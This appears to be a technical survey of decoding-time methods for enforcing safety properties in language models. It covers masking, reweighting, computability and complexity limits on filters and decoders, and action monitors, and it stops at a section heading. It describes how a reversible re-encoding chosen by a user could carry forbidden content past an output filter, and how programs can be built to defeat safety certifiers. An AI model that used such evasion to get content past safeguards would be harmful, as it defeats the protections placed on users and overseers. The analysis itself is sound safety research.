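# Enforcing semantic safety properties while a model generates: what decoding-time methods can and cannot guarantee

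## What it means to enforce a property during decoding

Decoding-time enforcement controls a generative model while it is still producing its output. Suppose a company wants its chatbot never to state a falsehood, or never to produce sexualised content. It can train the model differently, check each finished answer and discard the bad ones, or step in during generation and forbid or discourage some continuations word by word. The last approach works almost without exception for certain simple properties, such as the correct formatting of a data file. Properties that depend on meaning are harder to enforce, and people who claim to guarantee them mean quite different things by "guarantee".

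### How a model produces text, and where one can step in

A language model works on tokens, short strings of characters that are often words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the pick is a special end token. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, write as

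$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

The model's probability of generating a given three-token answer is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two.

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens or flattens them before the draw. The choice of rule affects the text a good deal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the prompt "Once upon a time," to one model under several settings. Greedy decoding produces a story about a girl in a small village, while sampling at a higher temperature produces one in which "the rivers ran backwards and the fish learned to fly".

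One can change a model's output without changing the model itself. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, separates interventions in training from interventions at the time of use, and divides the latter into changes to the prompt, the model's internal activations, and decoding. One can also add a filter that checks text the model has already produced and blocks or passes it.

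Training is expensive, and developers must repeat it whenever the objective or the model changes (Einbinder, Davidov et al., 2026, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*). A filter can block a response but does not determine what the user should get instead. Decoding-time methods avoid both problems. They work on top of whatever training the model has had, so "base model" here means the model with any safety training but before any decoding-time intervention.

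Decoding-time methods have the particular difficulty of judging unfinished text. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta et al., 2024), which treats decoding as a search through possible continuations, notes that many measures of alignment cannot score a partial output. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false as a complete sentence, but true if it continues "according to a myth older than space flight". A decoder that forbids the word "Moon" to prevent the false sentence also rules out the true one. If it allows the word, the false sentence is avoided only if the model goes on to add the qualification.

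### Form and meaning

Decoding-time enforcement has had its clearest successes with the form of the output. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data, and a JSON schema lists the fields a file must contain. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company makes its models follow a schema. Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the file but not halfway through a field name. On OpenAI's own benchmark, a model trained on complicated schemas scored 93%, and adding this constraint raised the score to 100%.

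Whether a string is valid JSON depends only on its characters. So does whether it contains a phrase from a banned list, which a very simple program can check in one pass from left to right. A semantic property, by contrast, depends on what an output means, states about the world, or does. For example, the documentation for OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* includes a request for the winner of the 2020 World Series as a JSON object. The Los Angeles Dodgers won, but an object that names the New York Yankees has the same form, so a constraint on form allows it. Such a constraint can even make an output less truthful. OpenAI warns that the model may invent content to fill the fields when the input is unrelated to the schema.

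Truthfulness depends on context that the text alone does not provide. "The prime minister resigned this morning" is true or false depending on the country and the day, and "Yes" is true or false depending on the question. To enforce truthfulness, a decoder needs some access to the facts, through a database, retrieved documents or a classifier's estimate.

For sexual content, the missing context is mostly about people and purposes. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI relaxed its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in February 2025 to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts. The blogger thezvi summarised the resulting rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Only sexual content involving minors was prohibited outright. Erotica depended on the circumstances, and the model could transform erotic text supplied by the user, for example by translating it. In December 2025,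 OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. The same love scene may then be fine for an adult novelist but wrong for a fourteen-year-old, and its text does not show the reader's age.

### Policies, and what it takes to enforce one

We can't discuss enforcement precisely without defining a violation. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, with every other output permitted. Because the set contains only strings, someone has to settle the context before choosing it. The set for an adult novelist differs from the set for a fourteen-year-old, and choosing the right one is a separate task from enforcing it.

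A decoding-time enforcement method is sound if it never lets a forbidden output through. It is permissive if it can still produce every permitted output that the base model could produce. A method that is both is exact. Either property is trivial to achieve alone. A decoder that answers every prompt with the same harmless refusal is sound, and an unmodified base model is permissive.

Enforcement is exact only relative to the policy as written. If a developer exactly enforces a list of banned sexual words, the chatbot can still write a sexual scene in euphemisms, but it cannot write a leaflet on contraception that needs one of those words. Amer and colleagues stress that enforcing a rule exactly does not establish that the rule captures what safety requires.

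Decoding-time methods enforce policies with two basic tools. One is masking, which sets the probability of some next tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If $A$ is the set of tokens still allowed after the text $y_{<t}$, then Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give the new probability of token $v$ as

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[v \in A]}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w \mid y_{<t})},$$

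where $\mathbf{1}[v \in A]$ equals 1 if $v$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise. Everything turns on how one chooses $A$. In the ideal case it contains the tokens that leave a completable prefix, a partial output that can still end up as a permitted one. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, illustrate this with the task of writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. Suppose the model has written "1+2". A further "+" is hopeless, because it would fix the even number 2 as a term of the sum. A further "2" is fine, because the output can still become "1+221".

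The other tool is reweighting, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely without excluding any. A common version uses the value of a partial output, the probability that it will end up safe if the base model finishes it. Writing $V(y_{<t}v)$ for the value once token $v$ has been added, Einbinder and colleagues describe a family of methods that sample from

$$\pi_g(v \mid y_{<t}) \propto \pi(v \mid y_{<t})\, e^{\lambda V(y_{<t}v)},$$

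where $\pi$ is the base model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. Say two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and values of 0.5 and 0.9. With $\lambda = 5$ their probabilities become about 17% and 83%. An exponential weight is never zero, however, so any forbidden output that was possible before remains possible. Reweighting of this kind can make violations rare but is never sound.

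Masking is not automatically sound either. Einbinder and colleagues' method masks every token whose value falls below a threshold. This would be sound with true values, because a finished output has a value of 1 if it is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden, and any threshold above 0 excludes the forbidden ones. But the true values are unknown, so developers estimate them with a guide, which is a learned classifier or reward model. A forbidden output passes if the guide scores it too highly. The method can also block permitted outputs, because a text that ends acceptably may fall below the threshold partway through.

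### The conditioned distribution

Even an exact method can damage a model's output. It may keep every permitted text possible and yet produce them in strange proportions, with clumsy or implausible texts far more often than the base model would have written them. What one would like is to remove the forbidden outputs and disturb nothing else. The conditioned distribution does this. It is the base model's own distribution restricted to the permitted set $C$ and rescaled to sum to one:

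$$P(y \mid y \in C) = \frac{P(y)\,\mathbf{1}[y \in C]}{\sum_{y' \in C} P(y')}.$$

*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the formal goal of constrained decoding as preserving the relative probabilities of permitted answers, so if one was three times as likely as another under the base model, it should still be three times as likely under the constraint.

Masking does not in general preserve the relative probabilities of permitted outputs, as Alpay and Senturk prove with a toy model. The only permitted outputs are "a" and "ba". The model begins with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops with probability 0.1, and after "b" it generates the required "a" with probability only 0.01. Without masking, it produces "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so "ba" should make up about 6% of permitted outputs. Both first letters can lead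 to a permitted output, so masking leaves their probabilities unchanged and then forces the rest, which produces "ba" 40% of the time. The mask is exact, but it still inflates an unlikely output more than sixfold. This happens because, as *GrammarRL* (2026) also observes, masking depends only on whether a prefix can be completed, not on how probable the valid completions are.

The value supplies the missing information. Applied one token at a time, the conditioned distribution is

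$$P(v \mid y_{<t},\, y \in C) = P(v \mid y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{<t}v)}{V(y_{<t})},$$

so each token's probability changes in proportion to how much that token raises or lowers the chance of a permitted ending. For the two tokens with values of 0.5 and 0.9, this gives about 45% and 55%, a much gentler shift than the reweighting with $\lambda = 5$.

Rejection sampling is a crude way to sample from this distribution without knowing any values. The base model writes a complete output, which is checked and discarded if it is forbidden, and then the model starts again. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that this gives the correct distribution but puts no limit on the number of attempts. In the toy model it would take about sixteen on average. It also needs a perfect checker for finished outputs. Enforcing the property during generation instead requires the value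 of each partial output. That value is a sum over possible continuations, and Pachet and Roy note that their number grows exponentially with length, so practical methods approximate it.

### Three things called a guarantee

The strongest claim is that no forbidden output will ever appear. Masking with a correct grammar justifies this claim, and Alpay and Senturk give a short proof. Each permitted token leaves a prefix that can still be completed into a valid text, and the end token is available only when the text so far is already valid, so any text that ends is valid. The guarantee holds for every prompt, including adversarial ones. It does not hold for a text that hits a length limit before its end token, and OpenAI accordingly lists cut-off outputs, along with refusals, as exceptions to its schema guarantee. It also covers only what the formal rule specifies.

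A weaker claim bounds the probability of failure over a stated distribution. Einbinder and colleagues prove such a bound for false interventions, which are changes to outputs that would have been safe anyway. If the base model answers every prompt safely 90% of the time and the threshold is 0.1, their formula implies that the method would change at most about 1.2% of the safe outputs. The bound assumes that prompts are drawn from the stated distribution and that the method uses true values rather than a guide's estimates. With estimates the proof may fail, so they instead set the threshold using a calibration set of held-out outputs already known to be safe. The bound does not cover prompts that a user finds by searching for awkward cases, because those prompts are not drawn from the distribution.

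The third kind of claim is a failure rate measured on a benchmark. Huang and colleagues steered a model with a reward model for harmlessness and measured the share of harmless responses on two sets of test prompts. The share rose from 43% to 100% on HarmfulQ and from 40% to 57% on prompts drawn from the HH-RLHF dataset. Even the 100% result is not a guarantee, because a measured rate is evidence about prompts like those in the test, and how well it predicts results on other prompts is an open question in each case.

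Amer and colleagues ask anyone who offers an assurance to distinguish proved guarantees from measured reliability. For rules defined by meaning or effect, they recommend specifying a tolerated error rate, along with the distribution of use and the adversary under which it applies. The following sections classify every claim as an absolute guarantee, a probability bound or a measured rate, and identify the formal rule, guide or set of prompts it depends on.

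## Theory: which properties any algorithm can decide

Masking guarantees valid JSON because a program can work out, after every token, which continuations still lead to a valid file. For some policies, no program can work out which continuations still comply, however much computing power it has. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that some problems can't be solved by any algorithm, and several recent papers apply computability theory, the study of these limits, to language models.

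### Decidable sets and Rice's theorem

A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly answers whether any given string belongs to the set. Checking a decidable set may still take far too long. The texts that contain a phrase from a banned list form a decidable set, and so do the strings whose brackets match.

The classic undecidable set consists of the programs that eventually halt. Suppose an algorithm D could always predict whether a given program halts on a given input. One could then write a program G that takes a program's code and uses D to predict whether that program halts when run on its own code. G then loops forever if D predicts halting, and halts if D predicts looping. When G runs on its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D cannot exist.

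A machine can, however, confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. It can therefore list all the halting programs by running every program in parallel and writing each one down when it stops. No machine can list all the programs that run forever. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by generating both lists until the program appeared on one of them. In general, a set is decidable exactly when one machine can list its members and another can list its non-members. Below, a set is "listable" (technically, "recursively enumerable") if some machine can list its members.

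In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide which programs have it. The proof turns each question about halting into a question about the property. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the property "never opens the safe", where opening the safe stands for any forbidden action. For any program M, one can write a new program that first runs M without any visible action and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe if and only if M halts, so an algorithm that recognised safe programs would solve the halting problem.

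Such programs can look ordinary. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a few lines of easily readable code that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Computer searches have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether the description of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) has at most 100 states. An algorithm can decide this by counting the states.

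### From programs to filters

Language models write code, so Rice's theorem applies to some of their output. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider a provider that forbids programs according to their behaviour, for example because they act as malware. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is permitted. Since checking whether an output is a program is easy, no algorithm can identify the permitted outputs in general either. They add that the result does not strictly apply in practice, where outputs and computer memory are limited.

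Amer and colleagues prove more generally that for any policy, whether or not it concerns programs, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable. Their filters, which they call guards, receive the prompt and the finished output and always stop. They assume that the model can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some sequence of random choices. Ordinary sampling without a length limit comes close to this, because a standard model gives every token a probability above zero.

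One direction is immediate: if an algorithm decides the policy, that algorithm is the filter. For the other direction, suppose that $F$ is an exact filter. We want to use it to decide whether an arbitrary string $w$ is permitted. The complication is that $F$ also takes a prompt, and it only has to be right about outputs that the model can produce in response to that prompt. So we run the model on all prompts and all random seeds, in a fixed order, until $w$ comes out. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string. Call the prompt that produced it $\pi(w)$, and run $F$ on $w$ with that prompt. The strings that pass form the set

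$$D_F = \{\, w : F(\pi(w), w) = 0 \,\},$$

where 0 means "pass". This set is decidable, since the search and the filter both stop. And because $F$ is exact, $D_F$ contains the permitted strings and no others. The policy was therefore decidable all along.

The same construction shows that every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a programmer could correct them with a table of exceptions and get an exact filter, which is impossible. A sound filter never passes a forbidden output, so it must block infinitely many permitted ones. Using a language model as the filter does not remove this limit, and neither does randomness. Every randomised filter that always stops gives the wrong verdict at least half the time on at least one output.

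Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, similarly conclude that no filter between an AI agent and the computer that runs its programs can block exactly the programs that behave like a given dangerous one. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because one can rewrite any program in infinitely many ways without changing its behaviour.

Pérez-Acle shows that the safe programs a certifier wrongly blocks can be short and simple to construct. For any sound method of certifying that programs are safe, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and takes an unsafe action, such as opening a safe, only if it finds one. A sound method cannot certify this program, because a certificate would make it take the unsafe action. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe even though the method cannot certify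 it. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than the certifier it defeated.

### What this means for a decoder

A decoder has an easier job than a filter in one respect, because it only has to avoid producing forbidden strings and does not have to judge every string it is given. For this case, Amer and colleagues show in a separate theorem that if the permitted strings are not listable, every generator that emits only permitted strings misses infinitely many of them.

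A machine can list everything a generator emits by running it on every prompt with every seed. If a sound generator missed only finitely many permitted strings, adding those by hand would give a complete list of the permitted strings, which is impossible by assumption. This argument does not depend on how the generator works, so it applies to masking, reweighting, retraining and any combination of these. If the base model could produce every string, no decoder for such a policy is both sound and permissive.

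The theorem's condition on the policy is stricter than undecidability. If a policy permits exactly the programs that halt, no filter can enforce it exactly, but a generator can. The generator picks a program and a number of steps at random, then runs the program for that many steps. If the program halts in that time, the generator outputs it. Otherwise, it outputs a fixed program known to halt. It never outputs a forbidden program, and every permitted program has a chance of appearing. If the policy instead permits exactly the programs that run forever, the theorem rules out any such generator. Safety rules for programs usually resemble this second policy, because no finite run can confirm that a program never does X.

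### Four policies

Amer and colleagues apply their results to policies of increasing depth, starting with bans on particular phrasings. Such bans are decidable even when they depend on some context, such as a rule that blocks "breast" unless "cancer" immediately follows it.

The second policy forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. These sentences use addition, multiplication and order, along with phrases such as "for every number" and "there is a number". A computer can easily check a single equation like 7 × 8 = 54, but claims about infinitely many numbers are harder. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a machine can list settles every such claim. If a machine could list all the true sentences, they would form such a set, so no machine can list them. No machine can list the false ones either, because a sentence is false exactly when its negation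 is true. A decoder that outputs only true sentences of arithmetic must therefore omit infinitely many true ones.

If the sentences may use addition but not multiplication, truth becomes decidable, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929. Whether an algorithm can decide truthfulness therefore depends on what the sentences can express.

The third kind of policy concerns what programs do. Rice's original theorem covers the results that programs return, but a program can delete someone's files without ever returning anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version for the sequence of actions a program performs. Programs that perform a harmful action are listable, since one can run them until the harm occurs. Safe programs are not listable, so by the generator theorem a decoder that writes only safe programs must miss infinitely many safe ones. For some requirements, neither the compliant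 programs nor the violating ones are listable. Pérez-Acle considers one such requirement, that a program must eventually answer every request. A program that has answered a thousand requests may fail on the next, and one that has not answered yet may still do so.

The last policy concerns harm caused through a reader. Suppose any program can be written as a message to a reader who carries it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Predicting whether a message leads to a harmful action is then as hard as predicting what a program will do, and no algorithm can do it. Amer and colleagues stress that this "is not a theorem about persuasion". Franco and Gershenson go further, describing a chatbot that leads a person to commit a crime as mathematically analogous to an agent that passes a program to an interpreter. They conclude that checking for this is impossible, but their conclusion requires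 a person who executes arbitrary programs without error or fatigue. People don't read that way, so the mathematics supports only the narrower claim about an idealized reader.

### Watching actions instead of predicting them

No filter can always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever perform a harmful action. Stopping the action when the program attempts it is much easier. Amer and colleagues define a monitor as an algorithm that sees each action just before a running program performs it and can stop the program there. If the harmful actions are a fixed list, an exact monitor exists, because it only has to check whether the next action is on the list and doesn't have to predict what the program will do later.

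Suppose a company wants to prevent its AI agent from sending payments. No algorithm can decide in advance, for every program the agent might write, whether the program will ever send one. But a monitor can let the program run and block the payment command. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling agents' actions at the system boundary over judging the text that requests them.

Monitoring actions does not help with a chatbot whose only action is to show someone a text. The forbidden event is then the delivery of a forbidden string, so the monitor has to judge the string before it is delivered, as a filter does. If the policy is undecidable, no exact monitor exists. The same limit applies to a decoder that checks every token. It can exactly enforce a ban on a particular token, just as a monitor can ban a particular command, but checking tokens one at a time does not make an undecidable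 property of the whole text decidable.

### How far the theorems reach

Every deployed model stops at some maximum length, so it can produce only finitely many outputs. Any finite set is decidable, since a table can hold the right verdict for each string. An exact filter for these outputs therefore exists for every policy, including policies that are undecidable over strings of unbounded length.

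A length limit guarantees that a correct table of verdicts exists, but not that we can find it. Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program would easily fit in a chatbot's answer. The right verdict on it is either "pass" or "block", so some table has the right entry, but at present nobody knows which table that is. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no algorithm can take a length limit and produce the correct table. If one could, we could decide any string by asking for the table for its length. They also caution that this result does not imply that an exact filter for a particular system is out of reach, or even that it needs a lot of computation. Anyone who claims either would have to show it for that system.

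One can also restrict the programs. If the number of steps a program may take can be computed from its text, an algorithm can run it to the end and see what it does. A time limit on all programs works too, but it changes the policy. Franco and Gershenson point out that a dangerous program with a long enough delay at the start does nothing within the limit, and so counts as harmless. That is fine if the program will only ever run under the same limit. It's not fine if a user copies it to another computer. (Checking can also be slow: Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes use nearly the whole time limit itself.)

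The most important gap between the theorems and practice is that infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare. For any probability distribution over outputs and any $\delta > 0$, some finite set of strings has total probability above $1-\delta$. A filter that passes only the permitted strings in this set is sound and wrongly blocks an output with probability below $\delta$. Amer and colleagues note that this works for every policy, so their theorem puts no lower bound on the average error. Someone still has to label the strings in the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every such set.

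How often hard cases come up depends on how one weights the strings. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, give a fast algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost all programs of one common kind of Turing machine, with the share approaching 100% as the programs grow. This works because the machine's memory is a tape with a left end, and a typical random program moves back and forth along the tape until it runs off that end. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, prove that for programming languages that encode programs about as compactly as possible, the share of programs on which any given algorithm fails instead stays above some positive number, however long the programs get.

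Neither result describes the programs that people and language models write. Pérez-Acle's somewhat more concrete simulations tested 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested, a check that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30%. With 32 steps it missed 0.2%, and with 128 or more it missed none at any length tested. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". The programs were random sequences of instructions, so the percentages do not carry over to a language model's code, but the simulations do show that an undecidable policy can be easy to enforce almost all the time. Average error does not measure how well a check works against an attacker who looks for the hard cases.

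### "Sexualised" and "false" in ordinary prose

These theorems all start from a given set of forbidden strings, so none of them shows that "sexualised" is undecidable. Whether a policy against sexualised content is decidable depends on how someone defines that set. A list of words gives a decidable policy. So does "every text that this classifier scores above 0.5", because a classifier runs a fixed, finite computation on any text. The classifier is then an exact filter for that policy, but it can still be wrong about which texts are sexualised.

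A developer might instead define the set as the texts that most members of some panel would call sexualised. No known algorithm reproduces such a panel's judgments perfectly, but this has not been proved impossible. A proof along the lines of Rice's theorem would need a procedure that turns any program into a text that is sexualised if and only if the program halts. Such a procedure exists for some contrived policies, such as one that counts a program as sexualised if it would eventually print an erotic story, but judging a love scene on the page does not require predicting what a program will do. More computing power will not settle a disagreement between two readers about the scene, because they disagree about which set to enforce.

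"False" is slightly different because English can express arithmetic, as in "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." A policy that forbade every false English statement and permitted every true one would therefore be undecidable. This doesn't show that a policy restricted to dates, capital cities or the careers of prime ministers is undecidable. If a developer defines "false" as contradicting a given database, and fixes how a program should read each sentence, the policy may well be decidable. It could still fail if the database is wrong or the program reads sentences differently from people. "The prime minister resigned this morning" is hard for a decoder to check because it lacks today's news, not because of the halting problem.

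### Meaning that survives re-encoding

A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does apply to outputs of bounded length. It starts from the idea that translation preserves meaning, so if a text is forbidden, its French translation should also be forbidden when the user reads French. They extend this to every reversible re-encoding, so if a string is forbidden, any re-encoded version that the user knows how to decode is forbidden too. They then assume that the model can apply any re-encoding a user describes, and that the filter has no information about which ones the user can reverse.

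For any forbidden text and any output that looks permitted, some re-encoding turns the forbidden text into that output. The model might have applied this re-encoding, and the user might be able to undo it, so the filter cannot rule out that the harmless-looking output carries the forbidden meaning. By the principle above, the filter has to block the output. The same applies to every other output, so a consistent policy can only forbid everything or permit everything.

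This does not contradict the bounded-length exception, as Amer and colleagues explain. Their policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas here whether a string is allowed depends on what its reader can decode.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the model can apply any re-encoding. Glukhov and colleagues concede this, citing the arithmetic mistakes that models made in 2023, but add that a model with a code interpreter might satisfy the assumption. Better models and tools have weakened the objection about mistakes, but most re-encodings of long texts have no short description, so no user could fit them into a prompt. A re-encoding that only swaps one particular harmless text for one particular forbidden text has to contain the forbidden text, so the user already has it. That leaves re-encodings that follow a compact general rule, and the theorem does not show that every harmless-looking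 output could come from such a rule.

The theorem is also limited to filters that see the output but not the user's input, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A decoding-time method normally has access to the prompt, where a user would have to describe the re-encoding, so it can try to recognise the request. But if the request is written as a program, working out what the program would do to the text raises the problem from their first theorem again.

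## Theory: the computation and the examples that enforcement needs

A length limit makes every policy decidable, but deciding it may take impractically long. Even a policy with a fast checker for finished outputs can be hard to enforce during generation, because a decoder has to act on prefixes. It must work out whether any completion of a prefix satisfies the policy and, to sample from the conditioned distribution, how likely the model is to produce such a completion. If nobody can write the policy as a rule, a program has to learn it from examples and may need a great many.

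### Masking and conditioning in one example

Suppose a model begins its answer with token $a$ 90% of the time and token $b$ 10% of the time. The full answer is permitted 1% of the time when it begins with $a$ and 90% of the time when it begins with $b$. For example, $a$ might open a love scene that the model nearly always makes explicit, and $b$ one that it usually does not.

As in Alpay and Senturk's toy model, masking changes nothing at the first token, because both choices can lead to a permitted output, so $a$ stays at 90%. Exact conditioning weights each token by its value:

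$$P(a \mid \text{permitted}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.009}{0.099} \approx 0.091.$$

The conditioned distribution therefore begins with $a$ only one time in eleven, compared with nine times in ten under masking.

The distortion can grow with length. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model generates five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the grammar allows a string that starts with 0 to contain only 0s. The seventeen valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. Each should come up one time in seventeen, but masking produces 00000 half the time. With 21 digits, masking would still produce the all-zero string half the time, although its correct share is about one in a million. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends this observation to speculative decoding, a common method for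 speeding up generation, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them.

We assumed the values of 1% and 90% here. A real decoder would have to compute them by summing over possible continuations, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ continuations of 20 tokens. Some sums of this size can be computed without adding every term, but we need to know whether this one always can.

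### Why a general shortcut is unlikely

Pachet and Roy prove that a general shortcut would also solve some problems known to be hard. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula that combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some setting of the variables. Checking one setting is quick, but $m$ variables have $2^m$ settings, and no known method is fast on every formula.

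NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here, "quickly" and "fast" mean that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many settings make a formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in #P. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a count above zero means that one does. Most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard or #P-hard problems.

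For any formula with $m$ variables, Pachet and Roy construct a model whose first $m$ tokens are fair coin flips between 0 and 1. Together these tokens set the variables. The model then evaluates the formula. If it is true, the model stops at once, and otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. Now suppose the only constraint is that the output must have exactly $m+1$ tokens, counting the end token. The model satisfies this constraint with probability

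$$Z = \frac{\text{number of settings that make the formula true}}{2^m}.$$

For the formula "$x$ or $y$", three of the four settings of $x$ and $y$ make it true, so $Z$ is 3/4. A fast method for computing $Z$ for every such model would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every formula, so computing $Z$ is #P-hard. $Z$ is the value of the empty prefix, which a decoder needs before it writes anything.

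This simple constraint fixes only the length and the ending, and a program can check it by counting tokens. The difficulty comes from the model, whose next-token probabilities are easy to compute one at a time but hard to add up over whole outputs. The same result covers lines with an exact number of syllables and text that must fill a gap between two fixed passages, because both include a fixed length as a special case.

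Finding the most probable output is also NP-hard. In the same construction, each setting that makes the formula true leads to one output with probability $2^{-m}$. Every other setting leads to two outputs with half that probability each, because the extra token is one of two with equal probability. So if the formula has a solution, the most probable output gives one.

A policy can cause the same difficulty even if the model is harmless. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) proves that generating a permitted output can be NP-hard even when the model gives every string a positive probability and a fast program can check finished outputs. For example, a policy might permit only strings that encode a satisfying assignment for a given Boolean formula. A decoder that reliably wrote a permitted string would solve SAT. A fast checker for finished outputs therefore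 doesn't guarantee a fast checker for prefixes.

The same paper considers algorithms that can query a model but cannot judge partial outputs. One simple policy permits only binary strings of length $D$ with an even number of 1s. Even with this policy, for any such algorithm there are models on which it needs at least $2^{D-1}$ queries on average, which is over a billion for strings of 31 digits.

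### Models and rules with little memory

Exact conditioning is easy when a constraint concerns only how the output begins, because one can start from the required opening and let the model continue. Pachet and Roy also point to a larger class of tractable cases, in which both the model and the rule need only a bounded amount of memory.

Hidden Markov models belong to this class. Such a model moves step by step among a fixed number of hidden states, and each state produces a visible observation at random. The next state depends only on the current one. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) adds a controller, a small machine that tracks the information needed to check the rule. If the rule is "visit state 3 exactly twice", the controller only has to track whether the model has visited that state zero times, once, twice, or more than twice.

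The algorithm can then work backwards from the last step. For each combination of hidden state and controller setting, it computes the probability of ending well from the probabilities one step later. All histories that lead to the same combination have the same probability of ending well, so one calculation covers them all. With ten hidden states and 100 steps, the algorithm handles 40 combinations per step instead of $10^{100}$ paths.

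The computation required grows in proportion to the number of controller settings, which can become very large. For example, to enforce a rule that no label may appear twice, the controller must track which labels have already appeared, and with 20 labels this takes more than a million settings.

This shortcut doesn't generally work for language models. Their next-token probabilities can depend on the entire text so far, so two different prefixes seldom give exactly the same probabilities for what follows. Nobody has a small controller for a property like "not sexualised" either.

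Exact decoding is not always more accurate than approximate decoding. Patel and Damiano compared their exact method with beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of promising prefixes at each step, on three sequence-labelling tasks. The exact method was more accurate at recognising activities from wearable sensors. Beam search matched its accuracy on activities in smart homes and on the structure of fruit fly genes, although it sometimes found no valid answer for the genes.

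### Worst cases and ordinary cases

If the usual beliefs about NP and #P are right, the hardness theorems imply that every fast algorithm fails on some combinations of model and constraint, but they don't establish how common those combinations are. Pachet and Roy's model evaluates arbitrary logical formulas to decide when to stop, which is not how a chatbot decides when to end a response. They observe that real models often miss a required metre by one syllable. This is consistent with their results, as they say, but we would also expect it from a model that is merely bad at counting syllables.

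The #P-hardness result also concerns exact values, and estimates can take much less computation. If we have a reliable checker for finished outputs, we can let the model complete a prefix 1,000 times and count how many completions pass. The estimate will usually be within about three percentage points of the true value, however long the outputs are. In the example above, this would be accurate enough for $b$, whose value is 90%. For $a$, we would expect about ten permitted completions, and the estimate could easily be off by a third. For a prefix with a value of one in a million, we would probably see no permitted completions. Doing this for every candidate token would also be very slow.

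Rejection sampling needs no values. In the example it would take about ten attempts on average, because 9.9% of the model's outputs are permitted. If the model complies 99% of the time, one attempt is nearly always enough. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of attempts by ruling out bad prefixes found in earlier ones, and it keeps the distribution exact.

Exact conditioning takes little computation when the base model rarely breaks the policy and a reliable checker exists. It takes a lot on prompts where the policy forbids nearly everything the model would write, and an attacker will look for those prompts. Semantic properties also often lack a reliable checker.

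### Prompts and outputs that no fast filter can recognise

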